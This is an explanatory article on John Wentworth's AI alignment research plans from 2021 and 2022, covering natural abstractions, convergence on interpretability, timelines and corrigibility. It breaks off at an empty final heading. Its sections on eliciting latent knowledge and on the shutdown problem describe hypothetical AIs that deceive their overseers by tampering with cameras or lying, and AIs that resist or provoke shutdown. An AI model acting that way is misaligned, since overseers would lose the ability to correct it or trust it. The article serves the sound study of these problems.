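# John Wentworth's "The Plan – 2022 Update" and its claim that alignment research was converging on interpretability

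## What did Wentworth's original plan of 2021 propose?

On 1 December 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, published a progress report, *The Plan − 2022 Update*. Its main news was that researchers from different camps were converging on one problem, which Wentworth took as a sign that his earlier prediction was starting to come true. He made that prediction in *The Plan*, a question-and-answer post of 10 December 2021, which also contains most of the numbers that the update revises.

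*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, describes the task of AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems are trying to do what people want them to do. The stakes are higher with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Researchers call their estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists their timelines. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes, by examining its internals. A paradigm is a research field's shared set of questions, tools and standards. Wentworth thought in 2021 that alignment was preparadigmatic, meaning that it did not yet have a paradigm.

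Wentworth's 2021 plan proposed two steps. The first was to resolve "our fundamental confusions about agency". Agency here means whatever makes a bacterium, a company or a program look as if it pursues goals. The second was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. Both steps had to be finished before somebody built an AGI that would kill everyone.

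Wentworth chose the ambitious target partly because it is the best outcome on offer. He gave another reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He would gladly settle for less, he said, for instance for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct, change or shut it down, and to help them do so. But researchers who aim at corrigibility can too easily persuade themselves that they are solving the problem while they walk around its hard parts. With human values the hard parts are in plain view. (He loosened this choice of target during 2022.)

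Wentworth knew of one strategy that might be easier and had no obviously fatal flaw, which was to have machines simulate human researchers thinking about alignment for a very long time. He was glad that others were pursuing it. He doubted it mostly because he did not expect machine learning to imitate people accurately enough until it was too late.

### What "fundamentally confused" means

Wentworth used "confusion" to mean that researchers do not know which questions about agency matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to break the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he saw strong reasons to think that most would fail on new kinds of systems. He contrasted this with launching satellites, where engineers know the subproblems and can be fairly confident that the same breakdown will work for the next mission.

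One of Wentworth's test questions is whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these cells, they soon gather around it. Each cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this behavior in terms of goals, information and a model of the world. But their working models, as Wentworth told AXRP, are systems of equations with some feedback loops, and nobody has a method for deriving the goal from the equations. The same problem arises on a larger scale with trained neural networks.

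Wentworth also asked what type of thing human values are. A standard answer is that values assign a number to each possible state of the world. Wentworth objected that people care about things in their mental models, such as trees and other people, and that the world consisted of quantum fields long before any human model contained one. By this argument, the inputs to human values must be concepts rather than world states, which leaves open what a concept is and how it relates to the physical world.

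Engineers often succeed without settling such questions, by building something, measuring it and improving it. Wentworth argued that this approach helps only people who can recognize an improvement. A company that tests many versions of its website will not become profitable if it measures the wrong thing, and extending the range of gliders will not get one to the moon. He wrote that researchers can devise stand-in measures of alignment, but he did not expect progress on those measures to bring an aligned AGI meaningfully closer.

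The glider comparison illustrates this claim but does not prove it. The claim depends on whether today's measures of alignment will still track actual alignment in much more capable systems. Someone who expects future systems to closely resemble present ones can accept all of Wentworth's analogies and go on iterating. His argument against that position is about generalization. Suppose researchers train many networks, compute a rough score of how modular each one is (how far it divides into semi-separate parts), and fit a curve to the results. The curve will work until an engineer tries something well outside the range of the data. An explanation of why modularity arises would let researchers reason about the new system too.

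Wentworth still saw value in engineering, and pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He also expected most of the labour of "understanding" to go into crossing the theory-practice gap, which means turning a correct theory into methods that work on real systems. He thought this gap would be very hard to cross the first few times and much easier afterwards, just as other solid-state devices came more easily once the first field-effect transistor worked.

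### Why he expected to go faster than MIRI

Theorists, mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already studied agency for years, with slow progress. Wentworth attributed this to MIRI mostly asking how to design an AGI with desirable properties, when it should have been asking how agents work in general. His main example is MIRI's research on "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves. He sees the problem as a first model of evolution, which researchers could extend with small mutations and then check against real organisms. MIRI framed it as a formal proof system proving things about its successor, which suits self-modifying AI with provable guarantees and very little else. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data for it.

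Wentworth wrote that MIRI was a very mixed organization and that his criticisms applied to different people there at different times and to very different degrees. He meant them to describe its median past work fairly, and he singled MIRI out because he still thought it was the best organization at this kind of research.

### Natural abstraction and the box of gas

The first piece of theory in Wentworth's plan was abstraction. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept, such as "tree", that many different minds trained in the same environment would learn. His April 2021 project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, had split the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday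 thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries.

His standard example is a box of gas, which he explains most fully in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Suppose an observer has measured the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed box almost perfectly. Each collision between molecules multiplies the small error in their velocities, so the error grows exponentially and soon swamps everything the observer knew about individual molecules. But collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, the best available prediction is the standard statistical spread of molecular speeds (the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution) for those three quantities. A superintelligence or an alien would do no better, because it too would start with some error. The way gas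 behaves therefore makes the three quantities a good summary of it for any kind of mind.

Wentworth had given a general version of this in August 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Take snapshots of the gas at successive times and call them M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ measures how much the later snapshot reveals about the first. It can never rise as n grows, because each snapshot learns about the past only through the one before it, and it can never fall below zero. It must therefore level off, and from then on each step passes along practically all the information that remains. Wentworth showed that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one snapshot equals some function of the next with probability 1:

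f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

The total energy in a sealed box satisfies this, but information about the exact position of one molecule disappears in the long run.

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof of the theorem but were cautious about what it implies for the hypothesis. The theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts apply at moderate distances. For example, the rotation speed of a gear matters to a person standing nearby but is lost in the noise a galaxy away. They also found no theorem implying that different minds would learn the same abstractions. The gas is a clean example of a short physical summary, but a favourable one, because physics already supplies the conserved quantities. For trees and cars, Wentworth had to rely on informal evidence, such as the fact that babies attach a new word to the right thing after one or two examples, even though there are astronomically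 many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later supplied part of the missing mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make identical predictions about some observations but may use different internal concepts. They ask when one agent can guarantee that its concept is a function of the other's, and prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient. Given the concept's value, the parts of the system must be statistically independent (mediation), and each part alone must be enough to determine that value (redundancy). Temperature meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Every chunk has the same temperature, and an observer who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in another. The theorem assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide their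 observations into parts, and some systems have no concept that meets both conditions.

### Why abstraction came first

Wentworth prioritized abstraction because he kept finding it to be the obstacle in otherwise dissimilar problems. To certify that a trained network contains no hidden agent, a researcher needs a rule for identifying part of the network as an agent, and physics provides no such rule. Getting an AI to learn human values requires specifying the things people value, which are mostly high-level objects. A limit on an AI's side effects has to count large changes to the world but ignore the motion of air molecules. Interpretability researchers need to translate a network's internal concepts into human ones reliably enough that they miss nothing important, or at least notice when they do. Wentworth reasoned that an obstacle common to so many known problems is probably also an obstacle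 in problems nobody has noticed yet.

Wentworth wanted to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that takes a simulated environment or a trained network and returns the natural abstractions in it, in a standard format. Researchers could then investigate questions they could otherwise only argue about, such as whether a network has a concept of a tree or of human values, and get graded answers comparable across systems. He suggested treating the computational circuits inside a network as the chain of messages in the Telephone Theorem, though he granted that nontrivial steps remained. He hoped to get the algorithms ready and leave their application to other engineers.

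After abstraction, he planned to work on "selection theorems", results about the properties that evolution or training tends to produce in the systems it shapes. Modularity was the first property on his list.

### The commitments that can be checked

*The Plan* is unusual among research agendas in the number of dates and odds it contains.

| Subject | Wentworth's position in December 2021 |
|---|---|
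| Success of the plan before AGI | Better than 50/50 |
| Arrival of AGI | Median of 10–15 years, so roughly 2031 to 2036 |
| A paradigm for agency and alignment | Within about 5 years, so by about the end of 2026 |
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions | Ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 |
| Change of strategy | Only if AGI were about 18–24 months away |

Wentworth acknowledged that several of these were guesses. His median for when AGI would arrive was a gut estimate, based on how much the previous decade had surprised him. A year later, in the comments under *The Plan – 2022 Update*, he explained why he hadn't put it closer to five years. He had expected the next big advance after the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to be harder than the transformer itself, and he was wary of hype.

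Wentworth based his five-year estimate for a paradigm on "eyeballing the current rate of progress". He wrote that he expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, but that whether anyone else would adopt it was a more open question. A paradigm with one adherent is hardly a paradigm in the ordinary sense, so the forecast could be correct if it only requires Wentworth to have a workable paradigm, but wrong if it requires others to adopt it.

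The algorithms had the earliest deadline, which Wentworth missed. He wrote in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that they "basically didn't happen". Chan, Lang and Jenner add that in April, September and December of 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon.

The 18–24 months in the last row is the time Wentworth allowed for putting together a makeshift solution from whatever understanding existed by then. He thought the work would take less than a year and added time for delays and a little iteration. Until AGI was that close, he expected even partial progress on the theory to be worth far more than anything else he could do. He therefore called timelines mostly irrelevant to his plan, even though he expected AGI in only 10 to 15 years.

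## Why did the 2022 update say that alignment researchers were converging on interpretability?

The 2021 plan relied on alignment acquiring a paradigm within about five years. A year later, Wentworth tentatively thought he could see its general shape, and in *The Plan − 2022 Update* he called this probably the most important update of the year. By early 2022, three theorists, Paul Christiano, Scott Garrabrant and Wentworth himself, were working on roughly the same problem. Interpretability researchers, who start from experiments on trained networks, were quickly approaching it too. Wentworth reasoned that a paradigm is probably forming when people with different starting points converge on the same question.

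Wentworth called the problem "abstraction, ontology identification, whatever you want to call it". An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a mind uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of matching an AI's internal concepts to human concepts or to things in the world. The loose naming matters because the argument works only if all these people meant the same thing.

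### What the theorists were working on

Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which he wrote with Cotra and Xu (2021), poses its problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage that should follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, and the problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

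An obvious method is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable training answers only for cases where they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of those cases right. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to the human idea of where the diamond is, and answers from those. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, and the training data contain no such cases, so training doesn't guarantee the direct translator.

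The rest of their report is a game between a "builder", who proposes a fix, and a "breaker", who invents a situation in which it fails. For example, the builder might penalize complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker replies that the predictor might represent the room in terms of low-level physics. The dictionary would then have to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules and molecules into diamonds, and it could grow larger than the model of the person. Or the builder might penalize reporters that wait for the predictor's final output, since the human simulator needs to see the finished footage. The breaker then imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. In that case the predictor can work out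 what people will believe before it works out whether the theft takes place.

ARC summarized the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and noted that this was closely related to ontology identification. That sounds very much like Wentworth's problem, though Christiano reached it by his own route. He worried that training might produce a competent system with its own goals, and looked for ways to learn what such a system knows without building it. Ontology identification turned out to be the most obvious obstacle, but Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

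Wentworth could point to less evidence for Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) covers Garrabrant's best-known work at the time, a mathematical approach to causality, and touches on abstraction. When a reader of the 2022 update asked which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic. He pointed to their in-person conversations and to an exchange in the comments under *The Plan*.

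Garrabrant had joined that exchange to defend MIRI, which he thought had been studying agency in general all along. In his account, MIRI's theorists focused in 2014 on reflection (how an agent reasons about itself), then on embeddedness (how an agent reasons about a world it is part of), and then moved toward abstraction. He wrote that he and Wentworth both now gave abstraction more weight than MIRI's earlier writing on embedded agency had. They endorsed each other's research programs but still differed over reflection, which Garrabrant considered more central and which Wentworth expected to become much easier once the rest of the theory was in place.

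Garrabrant argued that if the two programs had nearly the same target, Wentworth should count MIRI's slow progress against his own prospects, at least as heavily as if MIRI had spent half as long on his exact project. Garrabrant did not think this a large correction, since MIRI had averaged only about four researchers on its program over the decade, and Wentworth accepted the point. The same reasoning applies to the convergence argument generally, because the more certain it is that everyone has been working on one problem, the more their slow progress suggests that the problem is hard.

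The theorists' convergence is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Wentworth and Garrabrant talked to each other and argued on the same forum, so one may have influenced the other. Garrabrant partly answered this concern by noting that MIRI's staff for this research had turned over almost completely, twice, and each generation had still ended up with the same target. He attributed this to agency being a natural topic. Christiano and colleagues also observed that many researchers had called similar problems central over the previous ten years. That is good evidence that the problem is real, but it makes the 2022 convergence look less new.

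### What a label leaves out

Wentworth's evidence of convergence among experimental researchers was mostly the growth of interpretability research. Chris Olah's group had long been far ahead of everyone else, but other groups had caught up over the previous year and a half. Wentworth expected all of them to arrive at the problem he was working on, because anyone who interprets part of a network has to interpret it *as* something.

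Wentworth's main qualification was that many interpretability researchers had not yet absorbed the idea that their job was to map structures inside the network to structures in the world. In particular, they had not accepted that working out mathematically what kinds of structure the world contains is a core part of interpretability. He considered it approximately useless to match part of a network to an English phrase with no clear mathematical structure behind it, or to an arbitrary mathematical structure that does not fit the world.

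Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in an image network that appears in pictures of trees, and labels it "tree". People who read the label will fill in their own concept of a tree. But they can't tell from the label whether the pattern will appear for a bonsai, a palm or a bare trunk in winter, or whether the network is actually tracking something else, such as green texture against sky. They also can't work out what the rest of the network will do with the pattern.

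In the comments under *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth sketched what he would want instead. Every object is a point in a space of measurable properties, and trees form a cluster in that space. The concept of a tree is the set of numbers that summarize the cluster, such as its average and spread. A dictionary definition works more like a boundary around the cluster, and it handles borderline cases badly. The summary numbers also meet the two conditions that Wentworth and Lorell later proved necessary. Any decent sample of trees is enough to estimate the numbers, and for someone who knows them, looking at one tree reveals nothing more about the next.

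A commenter objected that the summary numbers will shift a little with the training data, and that because the edge of a cluster is large, small shifts will move many objects across it. The commenter suspected that most of the danger lies at those edges. This seems a fair worry, since an AI that is slightly wrong about what counts as a person might do harm, even if the same size of error about palms would not.

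Wentworth still expected the framing to spread fairly quickly, because interpretability researchers get fast feedback from their experiments. He also expected a lively debate about it over the next year or two. Another reader asked whether existing methods, which mostly found low-level features, would ever reach high-level concepts. Wentworth answered that this would take qualitatively different methods, which researchers in the field regularly invented. His prediction therefore depended on interpretability researchers changing both their methods and their understanding of their work.

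### The forecast

In December 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field of alignment would converge toward "primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets". "Internal language" is his phrase for the concepts a trained network has learned and how it stores them. He thought this work would naturally solidify into a paradigm, combining interpretability experiments with some kind of theoretical work on which data structures to map the networks' internals to.

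This prediction has three parts, and some could come true while others fail. The first, that research will shift to interpretability, is the easiest to check. One could count people, papers or money, though Wentworth did not say which he meant or how large a share "primarily" requires. The second, that these researchers will share his framing, is harder to check. Most of the field could take up interpretability but keep labelling features in English, which by his own standard would decode very little. The third, that a paradigm will form, also requires the theory to exist and experimenters to use it. Wentworth gave the shift in research a 40% chance, so he thought it more likely than not that it would not happen on this schedule. He gave no separate odds for the framing or the paradigm.

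Wentworth also predicted how alignment proposals would change if the shift occurred. He expected more discussion of complete strategies that directly read and write a network's internal language. Because such strategies mostly don't use a reward signal to instill the intended behavior, he expected researchers to lose interest in convoluted training schemes. He also expected more debate about which alignment targets, such as human values or corrigibility, a network's internal language can naturally express. In the comments he added that if the field moved this way, the large AI companies would probably follow and do a lot of useful work.

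### Retarget the Search

Wentworth's own example of such a strategy was Retarget the Search, which he had proposed that August in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He had noticed that people who propose elaborate training schemes often add that the scheme would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argued that researchers with such tools could use them to align the AI and skip the scheme.

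The proposal rests on two assumptions. Natural abstraction must hold well enough for the AI to have an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends. And training must have produced a general-purpose search inside the AI, meaning a process that can take in any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Given both, there are three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the chosen target.
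2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that the concept becomes its goal.

Wentworth expected the details to be messier. Researchers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language, since they might not find it there ready-made, and they would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search could settle on a bad goal. The method attracted him because it would eliminate the "inner" alignment problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers chose. It would leave the "outer" problem of choosing a good goal, so he did not consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Even so, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Retarget the Search had replaced ambitious value learning as the second step of his main plan.

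The early critics disputed the second assumption. One commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* pointed out that a system with the computing power for 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It must use shortcuts to find a few promising plans, and those shortcuts may contain most of its intelligence. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules of thumb for judging positions and tables of solved endgames are all designed for winning. An engineer would have to rebuild nearly all of them to make Stockfish maximize its number of pawns instead.

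Wentworth replied that many good shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide, whatever the destination. He also thought that one could retarget an adult human, given perfect tools for reading and editing the brain. He described an acquaintance who had been asked at work to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and ship books abroad by Christmas. People evidently have some process that accepts new goals. That process also calls itself to solve subproblems, so an editor would need to change only the "outermost call", the goal at the top. The critic granted that a trained system could have this design but still expected real ones to be much more specialized.

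The human example came up again in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, where a critic argued against the idea that a mind keeps its values in one place. In this view, a person's long-term values are spread across habits, drives, principles, relationships and ways of reconciling them, so giving a mind a precise new set of values would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. The critic imagined editing a man so that he would prove the Riemann hypothesis (a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life, including himself. An editor could make him enjoy number theory or plant a false memory of a solemn promise, but the critic thought the rest of his mind would override these changes over the years.

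Another commenter replied that people can easily ask themselves what they would do if they had completely different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their ordinary ones. So the ability to plan seems largely separate from the goals, at least for short periods. If an edit could start that kind of thinking and keep it going indefinitely, it would already redirect a lot of problem-solving power. General problem-solvers also constantly break problems into subproblems, which requires machinery that accepts new targets.

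The critic had already granted something similar, that people do take up an arbitrary math problem for ten minutes and that an early AGI could probably be directed to one too. After several more hours of thought, the critic grew somewhat more optimistic about keeping a mind on a well-defined research problem for decades, though it would lose perhaps nine-tenths of its effectiveness. Redirecting a mind toward human values seemed harder, because the edit would have to survive any amount of further growth in the AI. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about short-term flexibility, and the reply gives little reason to think that a redirected goal would last.

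### One problem or several?

A reader of the 2022 update raised the most direct doubt about the convergence, writing that Wentworth and ARC clearly shared the idea of mismatched ontologies, but that Wentworth put mathematical definitions first while ARC's approach was heuristic. The reader asked whether the mathematics was necessary or only a convenient way to reach the same answers.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they assumed that an AI's concepts might not match human ones at all. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI does some of its thinking in terms that a person would not even recognize as abstractions. Wentworth was betting that such cases are rare, because the world itself favors certain concepts. If he is wrong, a theory of natural abstractions will miss the parts of a network that matter most.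 ARC and Wentworth could also easily disagree about whether someone had overcome the obstacle they share. A reporter that answered honestly about the diamond would satisfy ARC even if nobody could write down what "diamond" means inside the network, but for Wentworth that would leave the main question open.

Interpretability researchers fit the claim even less well. Wentworth himself said that many of them did not yet see the problem as he did, so in 2022 their convergence was partly a prediction. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that most work called interpretability is not particularly relevant to his way of studying natural abstraction through networks.

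Experiments could in principle settle part of this by testing whether networks with different designs and different training data end up with the same concepts. If they do, Wentworth's bet looks good and the various research programs do have a common object of study. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not guarantee that networks will share concepts, because it does not establish whether real networks meet its conditions.

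There is some favorable evidence. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", different networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, and one defender of Wentworth's research cited an experiment in which the pattern held even for data unlike the training data. But researchers usually test this by checking whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two networks could both represent an oak as more like a birch than a bus but store that fact in different forms, and the match would not show what either network's concept of a tree is. To learn that, Wentworth wanted researchers to train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, work out what each one represents and in what format, and look for general laws about how patterns in the data come to be represented in the networks. At the end of 2025 he still described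 this as a wide-open area.

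## How did Wentworth's timelines, confidence and priorities change between 2021 and 2022?

Most of Wentworth's numerical estimates barely changed between 2021 and December 2022. He listed only two high-level changes to his plan, which were the convergence he saw among researchers and a looser choice of alignment target, meaning what designers try to make an AI aim at.

| | December 2021 | December 2022 |
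|---|---|---|
| Odds of success before AGI | Better than 50/50 | Slightly higher, with no new figure |
| Median time until AGI | 10–15 years | 9–14 years |
| Time to a paradigm | About 5 years | About 4 years, perhaps less |
| Alignment target | Human values | Human values in the long run; for early AGI, whichever suitable target an AI can naturally represent |
| State of theory | Work on abstraction under way | Considerably further along than expected |
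| State of practice | Algorithms due in the first half of 2022 | No algorithms; mildly behind |

The new ranges are the old ones minus the year that had passed, so Wentworth's expected dates for AGI and for a paradigm did not change, though he thought the paradigm was coming together somewhat faster than expected. He called his gain in optimism "pretty small" and noted that one year left plenty of time for bad surprises. The description of a podcast episode the following month, The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), still gave 10–15 years and better than 50/50 odds.

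### The private eight-year estimate

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth also disclosed an estimate he had not shared in 2021. Based on his sense of the rate of progress, he had thought the plan would take about eight years. He allowed about three for the core theory and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, with the two overlapping and the theory mostly coming first. After a year, he felt that progress had been as fast as he expected or slightly faster, which left seven years.

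Eight years is how long the work would take at its current pace. Wentworth's public odds also allowed for the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long projects take) and for the bad surprises he considered inevitable. So he published odds only somewhat better than even, even though he privately expected to finish around the end of 2029, at least a year before his median for AGI. His confidence rose a little in 2022 because he had expected events to go worse than his gut estimate, and that year they didn't.

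### How close he thought AGI was

A reader asked whether researchers had those 9 to 14 years. Wentworth answered with a timeline model he had drafted for the post and then cut. He thought deep learning was about one advance the size of the transformer away from human-level AI. If something improved on the models of 2020–2022 by as much as those had improved on the models before transformers, he would expect it to be at least human-level. Reaching that level might still take a few years after the advance, since transformers had taken two or three to look impressive.

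He estimated when the next such advance would come by looking at earlier waves of AI. Typically, excitement about a method lasted a decade or so and died down before a new method started the next wave. The transformer broke this pattern by arriving in 2017, only about five years into the deep learning wave. Another five years had now passed, so by naive extrapolation the next advance was due. Wentworth was "definitely nervous" about this. But the advance was already slightly late, and if it didn't come within another year or two, he would shift quite a bit toward expecting a long wait. He declined to list the remaining technical hurdles because a list might help somebody clear them.

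Wentworth put 20–30% on AGI in about five years. He put perhaps 5–10% on AGI arriving that soon without a new architecture, mainly through people connecting many GPT-style systems, which would become more intelligent by talking to one another, much as humans did through culture. If neither a new architecture nor this kind of collective intelligence appeared in the next couple of years, he expected timelines to get a good deal longer, and his median assumed that they would.

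The model makes the plan look more vulnerable to short timelines than the median alone does. AGI in five years would have arrived around the end of 2027, two years before Wentworth's private finishing date. The theory might have been ready by then, but much of the practical work would not have been. The estimate also depends on two intervals between advances and on a loose definition of a transformer-sized advance. Several smaller improvements could produce the same gain without Wentworth recognizing any one of them as the shift he was waiting for.

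### Theory ahead, practice behind

Wentworth reported that his theoretical work had gone considerably faster than expected, though he had spent less time on it than planned. He had found a satisfying proof that natural abstractions take a maximum-entropy form, at least in systems you can draw as a diagram of which variables directly influence which. A maximum-entropy description assumes nothing beyond a few summary quantities, as with the box of gas. He had not yet written up the proof as a paper.

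He was also thinking about "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to handle new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. His working hypothesis was that grokking is literally a phase change, like water freezing, and that training causes it by coupling the network to its environment. If so, understanding these phase changes would be the next step in matching structures inside a network to abstractions in the world. He warned that he might drop the idea within a few weeks.

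Practical progress had been mildly slower than expected. Wentworth had promised algorithms but reported only two small experiments, neither of them written up. He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple fixed rules, and this "basically did not work". He had also tried to calculate abstractions that were "local", in a sense he did not spell out, in a network that generates images, and that worked quite well. The Game of Life failure matters because a method intended for large trained networks should eventually work in a world with such simple rules. But without a write-up, outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in the theory or in the calculation.

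Wentworth had spent much of his time attending events, training new researchers (mostly in a program called MATS), and writing introductory arguments about alignment strategies that lacked a good standard source. He had said yes to nearly every conference and workshop in the first half of 2022, which he now considered a mistake. He believed his version of the training saved participants at least three years of working through the same bad first ideas, and he hoped to hand most of it over to others.

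Wentworth pointed out that fast theory and slow practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality. He thought the differences were too small to worry about much, but added "Yet." Time lost to conferences is a more innocent explanation, but it can hardly account for the whole delay, since by his own account an experiment takes a few days or at most a couple of weeks. He had also assigned five of his eight years to the practical work, and a good year for theory is little evidence of how long that work will take.

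### Why he had dismissed corrigibility

The change of target concerned corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction. Wentworth had mostly ignored it for two reasons. He doubted that it was a coherent concept, because lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks. He also expected value learning to produce much of it without separate work, since people want an AI to help them solve their own problems and to respect their judgment even when it seems foolish, and an AI that shared their values would do these things.

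The first reason came largely from MIRI's research. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs its own safety measures, and builds only agents that are also corrigible. They studied a small version of the problem in which an agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is an expected utility maximizer, which means it scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest average score. It gets points for ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

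Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. The agent then expects 6 points. If it can spend 1 point on a deception that guarantees they won't press, it expects 9, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved that the first problem arises whenever the reward for shutdown is low enough, and the second whenever it is high enough. Setting both rewards at 10 removes both incentives in this example, but only temporarily. A later account by MIRI researchers, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, explains that after any setback the agent expects less from ordinary work than from shutting down, so it again has a reason to get the button pressed.

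### What changed his mind

Wentworth had been arguing that human values include some corrigibility, so a separate theory of it was unnecessary. He began to reconsider after a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky replied that if people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants an AI to learn human values must also work out how to express corrigibility mathematically. Researchers would therefore need to solve this problem whichever target they chose. Wentworth noted that this was the lesson he took, and that Yudkowsky might have intended a different point.

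He then reread MIRI's old results and found them "not very impressive". People had tried a few hacks, which had failed. The only real barrier he saw was "fully updated deference", an objection to the idea that an AI will accept correction if it is unsure of its own goal. Such an AI would believe that people know its true goal better than it does, so when they reach for the off switch, it should conclude that it is making a mistake and let them turn it off.

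Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains how this can go wrong. To use made-up numbers, suppose an AI thinks its goal is equally likely to be red paperclips or yellow staples. Guessing would achieve 50% of the best outcome on average. Shutting down would achieve perhaps 60%, because people would then make the right product, though less efficiently. But the AI can do better than either if it avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which product is right, and then makes that product itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

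That would be harmless if the right goal were among the possibilities the designers had given it. But they may have got the possibilities wrong, in which case the AI will learn all it can from people and then do something those people would hate. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It asks people which color that is, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and starts making red paperclips.

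Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley group developed the approach being criticized, disagreed in an exchange printed with that essay. He maintained that the AI would let people switch it off. He also considered a rule for learning values a real advance over writing them down by hand, just as an algorithm for square roots is an advance over guessing. Yudkowsky accepted the second point but answered that a rule that learns the wrong values does nothing to make the AI accept shutdown.

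Wentworth took a position between theirs. He expected fully updated deference to defeat most people's first idea for a corrigible AI, but thought there were probably ways around it that someone would have to find. He thought it mostly showed that researchers had made a wrong assumption about what a corrigible agent's preferences are about. In a comment elsewhere, he guessed that a person and an AI should act together as a single optimizer of the person's values. The AI could still maximize something, but probably not a score defined over its own exchanges with the person.

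Later work gives some support to both sides. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The difficulty is therefore wider than a few failed hacks. But the theorems also indicate which conditions a corrigible agent might have to violate, which fits Wentworth's suspicion that an assumption is wrong. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* identifies one candidate, the condition that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes. An agent that won't sacrifice anything either to have the button pressed or to keep it unpressed seems to violate this condition.

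MIRI drew a much more pessimistic lesson. In the account reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's researchers call corrigibility "anti-natural", because the thinking that gets an AI around obstacles in a hard problem will also get it around its programmers' restrictions. They held workshops with capable mathematicians, and nobody had a really good idea. They concede that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. Wentworth's reading of the old failures seems reasonable given how few people had worked on corrigibility, but those failures are not evidence that a solution exists.

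### A natural concept, perhaps

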